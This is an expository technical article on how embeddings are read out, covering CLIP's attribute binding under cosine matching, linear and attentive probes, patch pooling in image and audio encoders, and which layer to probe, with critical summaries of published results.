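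Two labels whose vectors have a cosine of 0 can still receive equal probabilities. Suppose four labels have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are centered and have length 1. The first two are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. For an input with f = (10, 10), the scores are 10, 10, −10 and −10, and the first two labels each receive a probability of almost one half. To find out whether a model treats two labels alike, a researcher can compare their probabilities directly over a sample of inputs.

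## Cosine matching between images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, compares pictures with text by cosine similarity. One encoder turns an image into a single vector of 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version, and a second encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score for an image x and a caption y is

s(x, y) = cos(f(x), g(y)),

where f is the image encoder and g the text encoder. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible label and picks the caption with the highest score. The user fits nothing, so this is a fixed readout.

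In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded from cosine scores between images and captions that CLIP often behaves like a "bag of words" model, treating a scene as an unordered set of concepts. Their benchmark, ARO, tests whether the model can pick an image's real caption over altered versions with the wrong attributes, relations or word order. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the altered caption might be "a blue square and an orange triangle". Both captions contain the same words, so choosing correctly requires binding, or connecting each attribute to its object.

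Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, repeated the test on three synthetic datasets. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals in artificial colors or textures, and the color or texture depends on whether the animal is on the left or the right. PUG:SPARE, which they built, removes that link. CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 50% for guessing.

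### Probing each encoder separately

A failed match could mean that one of the encoders lost the information about which attribute belongs to which object, or that the cosine between their vectors cannot detect it. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore tested each encoder separately. For each type of object, they trained one linear probe on frozen image vectors and another on frozen text vectors to predict that object's attribute. Given a red cube and a blue sphere, both cube probes should predict "red".

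| Collection | Cosine, correct or swapped caption | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Cosine after a fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

The paper's main text describes the attribute–object pairs in the test set as new to the probe. The exact rule, given in the appendix, is weaker. The probes have seen each pair in training, but not the combinations of two objects used in the test set. For example, if "brown cube and red cylinder" is a test combination, no training scene shows those two together, but brown cubes and red cylinders each appear in training with other objects.

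The paper compares the probes with random guessing among all the attributes, which gives 12% on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE and 25% on PUG:SPAR. That baseline is too low for a claim about binding, because a readout that could identify the two colors in a scene but not match them to the objects would be right half the time. It would be right about 56% of the time on CLEVR, where one color combination in eight gives both objects the same color. The probes still beat these higher baselines by about 40 points or more.

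As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders from scratch to list the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text on CLEVR. Both scores are well below CLIP's, but the text score is far above 56%. The training neither rewarded nor penalized binding, and the text encoder evidently kept much of the binding information.

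*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports a related control. A scene counted as correct only if the probe ranked every object present above every absent one. Probes on untrained encoders met this standard for 60% of texts and 71% of images, compared with 100% and 96% for probes on CLIP. Training improved the vectors, but much of the probes' success doesn't depend on anything CLIP learned.

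Koishigarina and colleagues also increased the number of objects in CLEVR scenes from two to ten. Text probes stayed above 80% accuracy, while image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone was enough. The classifier stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects. Matching the same images to captions by cosine did no better than chance, and neither did a classifier on an untrained CLIP.

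Linear probes do much worse when they must identify everything in a crowded scene. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated images with 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of color and shape. They measured how much of the uncertainty about the objects each probe removed by reading the summary vector of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. A linear probe removed 14.3%, compared with 44.9% for a quadratic probe (which can multiply pairs of entries) and 48.5% for a deep network. Subtracting what the colors and shapes alone reveal left 0.8% for the linear probe and 37.9% for the quadratic probe. The success of linear probes on two objects therefore does not guarantee success on eighteen, although CLIP may behave differently from DINOv2.

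### Why the dot product fails

For a fixed caption, CLIP's score is a linear readout of the image vector. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product f(x)·g(y), a weighted sum of the image vector's entries in which the text encoder supplies the weights. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, so it too can draw only flat boundaries, but it learns its weights from labeled examples. The probe is the more flexible readout here because its weights can be fitted to the question, although researchers usually treat it as the simple readout that might miss something.

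A small example shows how both encoders can hold the binding while their dot product ignores it. Suppose the first number in each vector records which colors and shapes are present. The image encoder stores their arrangement in the second number, and the text encoder stores it in the third:

- image of an orange square and a blue triangle: (1, 0.3, 0)
- image of a blue square and an orange triangle: (1, −0.3, 0)
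- caption "an orange square and a blue triangle": (1, 0, 0.3)
- caption "a blue square and an orange triangle": (1, 0, −0.3)

A probe on the images can read the sign of the second number without error, and a probe on the captions can do the same for the third. But every image has a cosine of 0.92 with every caption, so cosine matching cannot identify the right caption. Standardization, the remedy for rogue dimensions, would not help, because it rescales each coordinate without moving values between coordinates. If a matrix moves the third number of each caption vector into second place, matching pairs have a cosine of 1 and mismatched pairs have a cosine of 0.83.

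In general, let the image vector be c + εs·p and the caption vector c′ + εs′·q. Here c and c′ hold the contents of the scene, p and q are the directions in which the two encoders store the arrangement, and s and s′ are +1 or −1 depending on the arrangement. If the contents have no component along p or q, the dot product is

c·c′ + ε²ss′(p·q).

The arrangement affects the score only through p·q, which is zero when p and q are at right angles. Even when they point the same way, the effect scales with ε², so a signal that a probe detects easily may hardly change the score.

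Koishigarina and colleagues measured this alignment by comparing the weights of the image and text probes, and found cosines of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three collections. They attribute the low values to CLIP's training, which never required the two encoders to agree on binding. Training raises each image's score with its own caption above its scores with the other captions in the batch. Those captions usually mention different things, so recognizing the contents is enough to find the right one.

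Binding also accounts for little of the variance in CLIP's vectors. Uselis and colleagues approximated the vectors for two-object scenes by adding one average vector for each color and object type. These sums explained 84% of the variance in text vectors and 71% in image vectors. Using one vector per complete object, such as "red cube", raised these figures to 92% and 84%, and the additional variance reflects binding. When they subtracted the color and type vectors, probes could hardly identify individual attributes but still recovered the objects from 99% of texts and 85% of images.

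Cosine matching can pick the wrong sentence when the signal that distinguishes the meanings is weak, even if every vector stores that signal in the same place. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025), a single-author preprint, gives an example with three sentences. The first two use different words but agree on a qualification, such as whether the speaker saw a pattern or only imagined it. The third repeats the first sentence's wording but reverses the qualification. Suppose the two wordings have a cosine of ρ and an extra coordinate stores the qualification as +ε or −ε. The first sentence is then closer to the third than to the second whenever 2ε² < 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the first sentence has a cosine of 0.92 with the reversed meaning and 0.90 with the faithful paraphrase, although the sign of the extra coordinate always identifies the meaning.

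### A linear map on the text vectors

If the two encoders store binding in different directions, a linear map might align them. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and replaced the score with f(x)·A g(y), where A is a square matrix that starts as the identity. They trained A to score each image's own caption higher than the other captions in the batch, including versions with swapped attributes. For the larger CLIP model, A has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in the encoders.

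The map raised accuracy on the synthetic collections to 94–97% (last column of the table above). The cosines between image and text probe weights rose to 0.65–0.78.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a map for a smaller CLIP model on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested the map on ARO and on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and plausible, and compared it with NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP's encoders on altered captions. The table also includes a map trained without altered captions.

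| Test (accuracy, %) | CLIP | Linear map | Linear map, no altered captions | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 64 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 59 | 81 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr) | 60 | 84 | 42 | 91 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48 | 81 | 32 | 86 |
| SugarCrepe, added concept | 73 | 81 | 83 | 87 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced concept | 80 | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped concept | 62 | 74 | 69 | 75 |
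| COCO, right caption ranked first | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The gains on ARO depend on the altered captions, without which the word-order scores fall below those of plain CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues made these captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives, which produces strings such as "a dirt with a small road". A map might learn to give garbled text a low score without using the image. This is possible whenever the image vectors share a common component m, because m·A g(y) is then a score that depends only on the caption. Replacing each image vector with the average one would show how much of the gain comes from this shortcut. The synthetic tests are stronger evidence of binding because both captions are equally natural.

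The map lowered CLIP's accuracy from 56% to 46% on ImageNet, where CLIP had to identify the main object in each photograph by matching the image to label captions. The map did not affect probes on the image vectors because it changed only the text vectors.

### Whether the map reveals an ability or adds one

If the text encoder gives two captions the same vector, a linear map cannot separate them. The frozen vectors must therefore have already contained the binding information, and in that sense the map reveals it.

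The map, however, learned the correspondence between the two encoders from labeled pairs. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of color and shape, and PUG:SPARE has 96 combinations of color and animal. If a scene's vector is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, and the text vectors for those objects are linearly independent, then a 768-by-768 matrix can send each object's text vector to any chosen image vector. Such a matrix would work like a dictionary with one entry per object, without needing a general rule for combining a color with a shape.

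The results on unseen pairs fit this account. Lewis and colleagues had built a stricter split of CLEVR in which some pairs, such as brown cubes, never appear in training. The map scored 1.29% when trained on that split and 94.3% when every pair appeared in training. Fine-tuned CLIP scored only 0.25% on the stricter split, so retraining the encoders did not solve the problem either.

Uselis and colleagues found the same difficulty without matching images to captions. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colors and object types, then tested them on objects missing from the training set. Probes on the predicted image vectors identified the objects in fewer than 20% of scenes, though they usually identified the separate attributes. CLIP seems to encode each combination of attributes in its own way, which would make it hard for two encoders to produce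 matching vectors for a new combination.

The evidence supports a claim about CLIP's encoders but not about the complete matching system. The encoders preserve the binding of familiar pairs, which plain CLIP cannot use. An added map can use it with little extra compute, but CLIP with the map is a new system with its own training data and weaknesses.

Researchers disagree about whether better training could make cosine alone sufficient. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no model of this type can represent both the basic contents of images and attribute binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. Their proof first requires an image of two objects to score higher with captions for those objects than with other captions. It then places the image vector where this preference is greatest, which makes the vector a sum of the two objects' vectors and so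 unable to encode binding. But the requirement concerns only the order of the scores, and a vector can preserve that order while having a small extra component that encodes binding.

Uselis and colleagues also provide a counterexample. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, scored them by cosine and tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models reached high accuracy after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. In most of these experiments the "images" were sequences of symbols, so the result shows that cosine can support binding in principle, but not that models would learn binding from ordinary photographs.

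Kang and colleagues propose keeping CLIP's encoders but changing the readout. Their method computes the cosine between every image patch and every word, then uses a small network to turn the resulting grid into a score. They report consistent gains over CLIP-like models across several benchmarks.

### High cosine with low accuracy

Some developers use cosine similarity to judge a model's internal vectors as well as its image-caption matches. In latent visual reasoning, a model that takes images and text generates a few vectors before answering a question about an image. Training pulls these vectors towards an encoding of the relevant part of the image, and developers often treat a closer match as a sign of better reasoning.

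In the preprint *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested that assumption on five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They measured accuracy on V*Bench, which has 191 questions about details in cluttered images. They also replaced the intermediate vectors with zeros to find out whether the model needed them.

| Variant | Cosine with visual target | Accuracy (%) | Change with vectors set to zero (points) |
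|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2 | −2.6 |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 71.7 | −2.6 |
| Matching stopped partway through training | 0.464 | 69.6 | −1.1 |
| Vectors in two groups, matched first to a wider region and then to the exact one | 0.777 | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| The same two groups, with an unmatched group between them | 0.769 | 57.1 | +2.1 |

The correlation between cosine and accuracy was −0.94, but with only five variants, this mostly reflects the gap between the two variants with grouped vectors and the other three. Among those three, accuracy rises slightly with cosine, though the whole difference is four questions. The correlation's 95% interval, −0.987 to −0.611, accounts for chance in the answers but not for differences between training runs. The results show that a large rise in cosine can accompany a large fall in accuracy, but they don't establish a general inverse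 relationship.

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer. Probes on the intermediate vectors scored between 33% and 42%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common answer. Probes on the later state from which the model produces its answer scored between 49% and 69%. The low scores on the intermediate vectors are weak evidence by themselves, since each probe had only about 150 training examples for vectors with 2,048 entries. The interventions are more convincing because they require no probe. Setting the vectors to zero, adding noise to them or substituting vectors from another question never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points (eight questions), so the model barely used the vectors whose quality the cosine was measuring.

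## Summary vectors that lose local information

CLIP's score uses one vector per image, but its image encoder computes many more. A vision transformer, the design behind most current image encoders, cuts a picture into square patches and produces a vector for each one. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224-pixel picture yields 196 vectors. Many encoders add a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them, like BERT's CLS vector. Audio encoders often split a spectrogram into patches in the same way. A spectrogram shows a sound as an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

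Standard tests usually use a single summary vector, either the class token or the average of the patch vectors. If turning many vectors into one (pooling) loses a detail, no probe on the summary can find it, even when a patch vector holds it.

### Four protocols for testing an image encoder

The common protocol that takes the least compute is k-nearest-neighbor classification (k-NN). It stores the summary vectors of labeled images and gives a new image the most common label among the k closest vectors, so it has no weights to train. A linear probe applies trained weights to the same summary vectors. An attentive probe uses the patch vectors instead, learns how much weight to give each one, and passes the weighted sum to a linear classifier. Fine-tuning trains the encoder together with a classifier.

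Each protocol has more freedom than the one before, but not every protocol includes the previous one as a special case. An attentive probe can imitate a linear probe on the patch average by weighting all patches equally, but it can't imitate a linear probe on the class token if it reads only the patches. Fine-tuning produces a new encoder, so it is not a readout of a frozen representation.

The term "linear probe" can refer to probes on different summary vectors. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits one linear probe to the average patch vector and another to the class token, and reports the higher of the two scores in its main results.

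### How averaging dilutes a local signal

Suppose one coordinate of the patch vectors responds to a small object. In the single patch that contains the object, the coordinate rises by s. In all 196 patches it also carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio in the right patch is s/σ. After averaging,

signal = s/196,

noise = σ/√196 = σ/14,

ratio = (s/196) / (σ/14) = (1/14) · (s/σ).

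Averaging the 196 patches reduces the signal-to-noise ratio fourteenfold. Suppose the object raises one patch's value by s = 5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each patch, and half the test images contain the object. Thresholding that patch's value classifies 99.4% of the images correctly, while thresholding the average classifies 57% correctly. A linear probe can multiply the average by 196 to restore the signal, but this also multiplies the noise by 196.

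The loss depends on how much of the picture the object covers. If it covers m patches, the signal-to-noise ratio after averaging is m/14 times that of one patch, so averaging does as well as reading a single patch when m is 14 and better when m is larger. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for photographs of one big object. The example also favors averaging by assuming that the noise is independent across patches. If the noise were identical in every patch, averaging would not reduce it, and the ratio for an object covering one patch would fall 196-fold.

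An attentive probe's attention needs to be only roughly focused on the right patch. If the probe gives that patch a tenth of the total weight and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the signal-to-noise ratio is still 84% of s/σ.

In the preprint *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this on SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is an encoder trained on images and captions. They drew scenes with one small target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. Some of these shared the target's color and others its shape, but none shared both. A probe had to identify the target's color and shape in a scene and in an edited copy with a different answer. Guessing gets both scenes right 2.8% of the time.

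Probes on the average patch vector or on SigLIP's own summary got at most 3.5% of the pairs right. An attentive probe with a single learned query got 93.5%, and a probe that received only the patches covering the target got 99.3%. All of these probes were small nonlinear networks, so the probes on the summaries did poorly even though they could draw curved boundaries. When the target was alone on the canvas, they were almost perfect.

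The results on photographs were less clear-cut. The probe had to answer two questions about the same picture, such as the colors of the upper and the lower animal. A probe given the summaries got about 4% of pairs right, an attentive probe guided by the question got 17%, and a probe given the right patches got 33%. Pooling caused part of the failure, but two thirds of the pairs remained wrong even when the probe received the right patches.

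### Linear pooling that ignores order

Combining the vectors in a different way does not help if the new method is also linear and ignores their order. The preprint *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (Talhi, Wolf and Monod, 2026) proves this for graph neural networks, which produce a vector for each node of a graph, such as each atom of a molecule. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so a readout should give the same answer for every numbering.

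Let f be a linear readout of the list of node vectors u, and let hu be the same list in a different order h. Order independence means that f(u) = f(hu) for every h. Averaging over all orders, and using linearity to move the average inside f, gives

f(u) = average over h of f(hu) = f(average over h of hu).

Averaging a list over all its orders puts the mean vector in every position, so the readout can depend only on the mean. The general theorem is that a linear readout that respects a finite group of symmetries depends only on the part of the node vectors that those symmetries leave unchanged.

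For example, every such readout gives the same output for two nodes with values 1 and 3 as for two nodes with values 2 and 2. A nonlinear readout can distinguish them by the sum of squares (10 versus 8) or the maximum (3 versus 2). The argument doesn't depend on the graph's edges, so it also applies to image patches. It doesn't apply to attentive probes, because their weights depend on the vectors, which makes the weighted sum nonlinear.

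The preprint's experiments are weaker evidence of hidden information than its theorem. Talhi and colleagues tested their new readout with random, untrained encoders on 36 pairs of graphs that are hard to tell apart. Standard pooling gave the two graphs in a pair almost identical vectors, while the new readout separated 33 pairs. But the new readout also receives the graph itself. For example, every node in a hexagon or in a pair of separate triangles has two neighbors, so a standard network that starts from identical node features gives all of them the same vector. The node vectors can't distinguish these two graphs, so any difference the readout finds must come from the graph itself.

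Results on real molecules were mixed. Replacing sum pooling improved the score on MolHIV, a classification test, from 0.71 to 0.78 (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing). It worsened the average error on ZINC, a regression test, from 0.38 to 0.61.

### MAE and DINO

How much local information pooling loses depends on how the encoder was trained. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which never requires one vector to describe the whole image. DINO learns to produce matching summary vectors for different crops and distortions of an image, so it directly trains the kind of vector that the standard protocols use.

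Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared the two with many other encoders on ImageNet. These are the results for MAE and DINO with vision transformers of the same size:

| Protocol (ImageNet accuracy, %) | MAE | DINO | DINO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 46.1 | 76.1 | 30.0 |
| Linear probe | 67.7 | 77.3 | 9.6 |
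| Attentive probe, 32 queries | 75.6 | 77.8 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.6 | 82.8 | −0.8 |

The fine-tuning scores come from the encoders' original papers, which used different training setups, so the difference between them is too small to mean much. The first three rows are a better comparison. Across them, DINO's lead shrinks from 30 points to about 2 without any change to either encoder. Averaging MAE's patches instead of reading its class token gives 66.7%, so MAE looks weak with both standard summaries.

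Pooling may not explain all of MAE's deficit under k-NN. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) found that normalizing the coordinates greatly helped some encoders, especially those trained on masked images, but made no difference to DINO. The problem is unequal scales, which also affect cosine similarity. A trained classifier can correct for this and similar problems. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports that removing noise related to patch position hardly changed the scores of linear and attentive probes, which can learn to ignore it.

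Other work finds similar differences between encoders. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint on another patch-reading probe, reports that the class token dominates for DINOv2, DINO's successor, while MAE benefits from a learned order of reading the patches. V-JEPA is a video encoder that learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip's representation. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier 17% improvement from using attentive pooling with V-JEPA on Kinetics-400, a collection of human action videos.

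### The efficient probe

Psomas and colleagues call their attentive probe "efficient probing". Let X be the matrix whose columns are the N patch vectors, each with D entries. The probe learns M query vectors u₁, …, u_M, also with D entries each, and computes

a_j = softmax(Xᵀu_j),

y_j = W_j X a_j,

y = (y₁, …, y_M).

The product Xᵀu_j measures how well each patch matches query j, and the softmax turns these numbers into weights a_j that add up to 1. X a_j is then a weighted average of the patches. The matrix W_j reduces this average to D/M numbers, and joining the M results gives y, which again has D entries and is the input to a linear classifier.

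With D = 768 and 32 queries, the efficient probe has about 1.4 million parameters: 24,576 in the queries, 589,824 in the matrices W_j, and 769,000 in the classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A plain linear probe has only the classifier. Earlier attentive probes also learned a key matrix K and computed the weights from (KX)ᵀq. This equals Xᵀ(Kᵀq), so the efficient probe learns the vector Kᵀq directly, without K. With 12 queries, both versions reached 75.1% on MAE, but the older one had 1.95 million parameters and the new one 1.36 million.

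### What the attentive probe adds

As with any strong probe, part of an attentive probe's advantage may come from its size or from what it learned from its labels, which number more than a million here.

The number of parameters explains little of the attentive probes' advantage over the linear probe. The simplest attentive probe that Psomas and colleagues tested has one query and no matrices W_j, so it adds only 769 parameters to the linear classifier's 769,000. It scored 71.7% on MAE, 5 points more than the linear probe on the average of the patches. A version of the efficient probe with 48 queries and a shorter output scored 70.3% with slightly over 200,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the linear probe.

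The matrices W_j contribute too. Removing them from the 12-query probe lowered its score from 75.1% to 72.1%. Adding one such matrix to the plain average raised the score from 66.7% to 68.0%. But two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so the larger probe could not compute anything that the smaller one couldn't, and the 1.3-point gain must come from how the probes were fitted. Differences of about a point between probes are therefore weak evidence about an encoder.

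The most direct test applies a probe to a task it was not trained for. Psomas and colleagues trained the efficient probe on one collection of images, froze it, and ran k-NN on its outputs for a different collection. After training on photographs of food, the probe raised MAE's k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 46.1% to 58.2%. After training on cars, it raised the accuracy on food from 28.8% to 42.0%. Training on car models can't teach a probe the names of dishes, so this improvement must come from a better way of reading MAE's vectors. A probe trained on ImageNet itself reached 70.5% on ImageNet. Its 12-point advantage over the food-trained probe could come from knowledge of the classes, patch weights better suited to them, or both.

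The probes also relied mostly on the labeled object. When Psomas and colleagues replaced one query's weights with equal weights, accuracy dropped more if that query had concentrated its weights on the object. A probe that relied on the background, such as water behind a fish, would not show this pattern.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) argues for applying the same attentive probe to every encoder, in its case one with about 15.9 million parameters, so that none gets a larger or better-matched readout. This rules out an advantage from probe size, but an identical probe can still favor one encoder. For example, a linear probe on the class token is the same size for MAE and DINO but suits DINO far better.

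### Sounds that overlap

Sound recordings are harder to summarize in a single vector because several sounds can occur at once. In a street recording, traffic may last for the whole clip and a dog's bark for half a second. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) tested ten pooling methods on six audio encoders of the same size, all trained on some form of masked sound. The paper reports 13 datasets in its abstract and 15 in its list of contributions, while its appendix describes 14.

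Rauch and colleagues' own method, binarized prototypical probing, doesn't average at all. It learns about 20 prototype vectors per class, each with only +1 and −1 as entries, and computes

score_j = the largest cosine between prototype p_j and any patch vector.

A linear classifier then takes the scores as input. A ten-second clip has 512 patches, and one good match is enough for a high score, so the other 511 can't dilute it. Noise in the other patches can still hide a weak match, because the largest of 512 independent noise values is usually about three standard deviations above zero.

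The table gives results on AudioSet-20k, a collection of audio clips with several labels each. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't.

| Encoder | Linear probe on class token | Attentive probe | Binarized prototypes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MAE | 8.4 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 37.1 |
| ASiT | 18.4 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
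| BEATs | 24.7 | 21.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 40.9 |

The prototypes closed 63% of the gap between the linear probe and fine-tuning for EAT, the figure that Rauch and colleagues emphasize. They closed 58% for SSLAM, about half for A-MAE and BEATs, and only 13% for ASiT. The remaining gap does not show that the frozen vectors contain information the prototypes missed, because fine-tuning changes the encoder.

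Overlapping sounds are only part of the explanation. On a dataset of single spoken commands, with one label per clip, A-MAE scored 12.4% with a linear probe on the class token and 84.9% with an attentive probe. Attentive probes often matched or beat the prototypes on single-label clips, so one well-chosen summary can be enough when there is only one sound to identify.

Keeping every vector does not solve the problem either. One of the ten methods concatenates all 512, which loses no information but gives the linear classifier 393,216 inputs per clip. On FSD50K, another collection of sound events, this lowered ASiT's score from 39.6 to 9.9. A linear classifier on the concatenated vectors can reproduce any linear probe on the average patch, but the training data were not enough to find a good classifier.

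Rauch and colleagues also tested versions of three encoders with additional supervised training on AudioSet's labels. With this version of EAT, the linear probe scored 44.3 on AudioSet-20k and the prototypes 44.6, and with SSLAM the linear probe scored higher than the prototypes. The extra training had put the relevant information into the class token. On bird recordings, where those labels helped little, the prototypes still scored higher than the linear probe.

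### Rankings of encoders

A better readout raises some encoders' scores much more than others, so the choice of readout can affect comparisons between encoders. But it changes their ranking less often than you would expect from the size of the gains.

Psomas and colleagues point out that MAE overtakes BYOL with the efficient probe, and that CAPI, another encoder trained on masked images, overtakes CLIP. But MAE leads by only 0.5 points and CAPI by only 0.2, and the BYOL encoder is an older convolutional network. The linear and efficient probes rank the seven base-size vision transformers in the same order. The order changes more among the nine large ones, where DINOv2 falls from a tie for second to fifth.

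In Rauch and colleagues' averages over five general collections, the only big change in the ranking of audio encoders is that ASiT falls from second place to last, although they describe the ranking as completely reshuffled. BEATs stays first, and the other four keep their order except that EAT and SSLAM, less than 0.1 points apart under the prototypes, trade places. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) likewise reports the same order of three image tokenizers under k-NN and an attentive probe, but the gaps are smaller under the attentive probe. With 192 tokens per image, the best tokenizer led the weakest by 15 points under k-NN and by 4 under the attentive probe.

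Marks and colleagues give the best evidence for the simple protocols. They tested 26 encoders on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. Linear-probe rankings on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.85 with the rankings on the other datasets, and k-NN rankings had one of 0.84. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor, even of fine-tuning results on the other datasets.

But the rankings on the other datasets also came partly from linear probes and k-NN. If a protocol underrates an encoder on ImageNet because of its summary vector, it will probably underrate it elsewhere too, which raises the correlation. Marks and colleagues did not test attentive probes. The correlation also compares rankings rather than accuracies, and they warn against using ImageNet scores to predict absolute accuracy on other data. Someone choosing among very different encoders can reasonably start with linear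 scores. For two encoders with close scores and different training, such as CAPI and CLIP, an attentive probe could reverse the choice.

Marks and colleagues also dispute the usual account of MAE. They attribute its large gap between linear probing and fine-tuning to the vision transformer, because DINO and another method, MoCo-v3, both showed relatively higher fine-tuning scores with a vision transformer than with a convolutional network. The architecture may well contribute, but Psomas and colleagues compared MAE and DINO on the same vision transformer, and fine-tuning beat the linear probe by 15.9 points for MAE and by 5.5 for DINO. The training method must account for much of that difference between the two methods.

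## Choosing the layer and reusing the output head

Testing an encoder requires choosing a layer as well as a way of pooling its vectors. Most tests read only the last layer, which can make an encoder look worse than it is if an earlier layer holds the property in a more readable form. Researchers often track a network's progress from layer to layer by applying its output head, which turns the last layer's vectors into an answer, to the earlier layers too. This can make the later layers look better than they are, because the head was trained only on the last layer.

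### Why the last layer specializes

Each block of a transformer adds its result to the vectors it receives:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where h_ℓ is a token's vector after block ℓ. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In a language model with L blocks, the output head turns h_L into a score for every possible next token. Training therefore pushes the last layer to make the next token easy to read with one linear map, and nothing pushes it to keep other properties easy to read.

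Suppose a film review breaks off at "I watched it on a". Only the output head uses the last layer's vector for "a". That vector has to favor words such as "plane" or "Friday", and the reviewer's opinion of the film helps little with that. A middle layer's vectors have more uses because later blocks use them too, including when processing later words.

The final vector still almost certainly identifies the whole prompt, so the opinion may still be there but be harder for a simple readout to extract.

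*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with an average improvement of between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often near the middle of the network.

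The first of these results is weaker than it sounds because it only requires that some intermediate layer beat the last one. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by chance, one of the first 23 would score highest on 23 out of 24 tasks on average. The size of the gains and the consistent position of the best layers are better evidence. The tasks also include clustering and reranking, which compare vectors directly, so a few dominant coordinates may have lowered the last layer's scores, as they did in BERT.

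Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. Take the matrix Z of a prompt's token vectors, compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get pᵢ. The entropy

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

is zero if all the token vectors lie along one direction and grows as they spread over more directions. In models that generate text from left to right, this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the explanation is that these layers have discarded noise while keeping what matters. But BERT's entropy changes much less with depth, and its middle layers still beat its last, so the dip can't be the whole explanation.

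### Distribution shift in image encoders

Among image models, Skean and colleagues found the same mid-depth pattern only in those that generate images piece by piece. They concluded that the training objective is the main cause. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) object in *Layer by layer, module by module* that these tests used ImageNet, which was part of the encoders' training data. Testing on images from the training data may hide a weakness of the last layer.

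They fitted linear probes to the class token at every layer of one vision transformer, which had 86 million weights and had learned to label ImageNet pictures. The 11 test collections ranged from photographs of flowers to small pictures with added noise. The last layers did well on the flowers, but accuracy on the noisy pictures peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. When they fine-tuned the encoder on each collection and repeated the test, the last layer became the best.

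Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, the difference between the training pictures and the test pictures, is the primary cause of the decline, but their experiment does not isolate it. They had no direct measure of shift and ranked the collections by the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, so a collection that is difficult for other reasons also counts as shifted. Fine-tuning also both exposes the encoder to the new pictures and trains its last layer on the labels that the probe will predict, so the recovery of the last layer fits the specialization account just as well.

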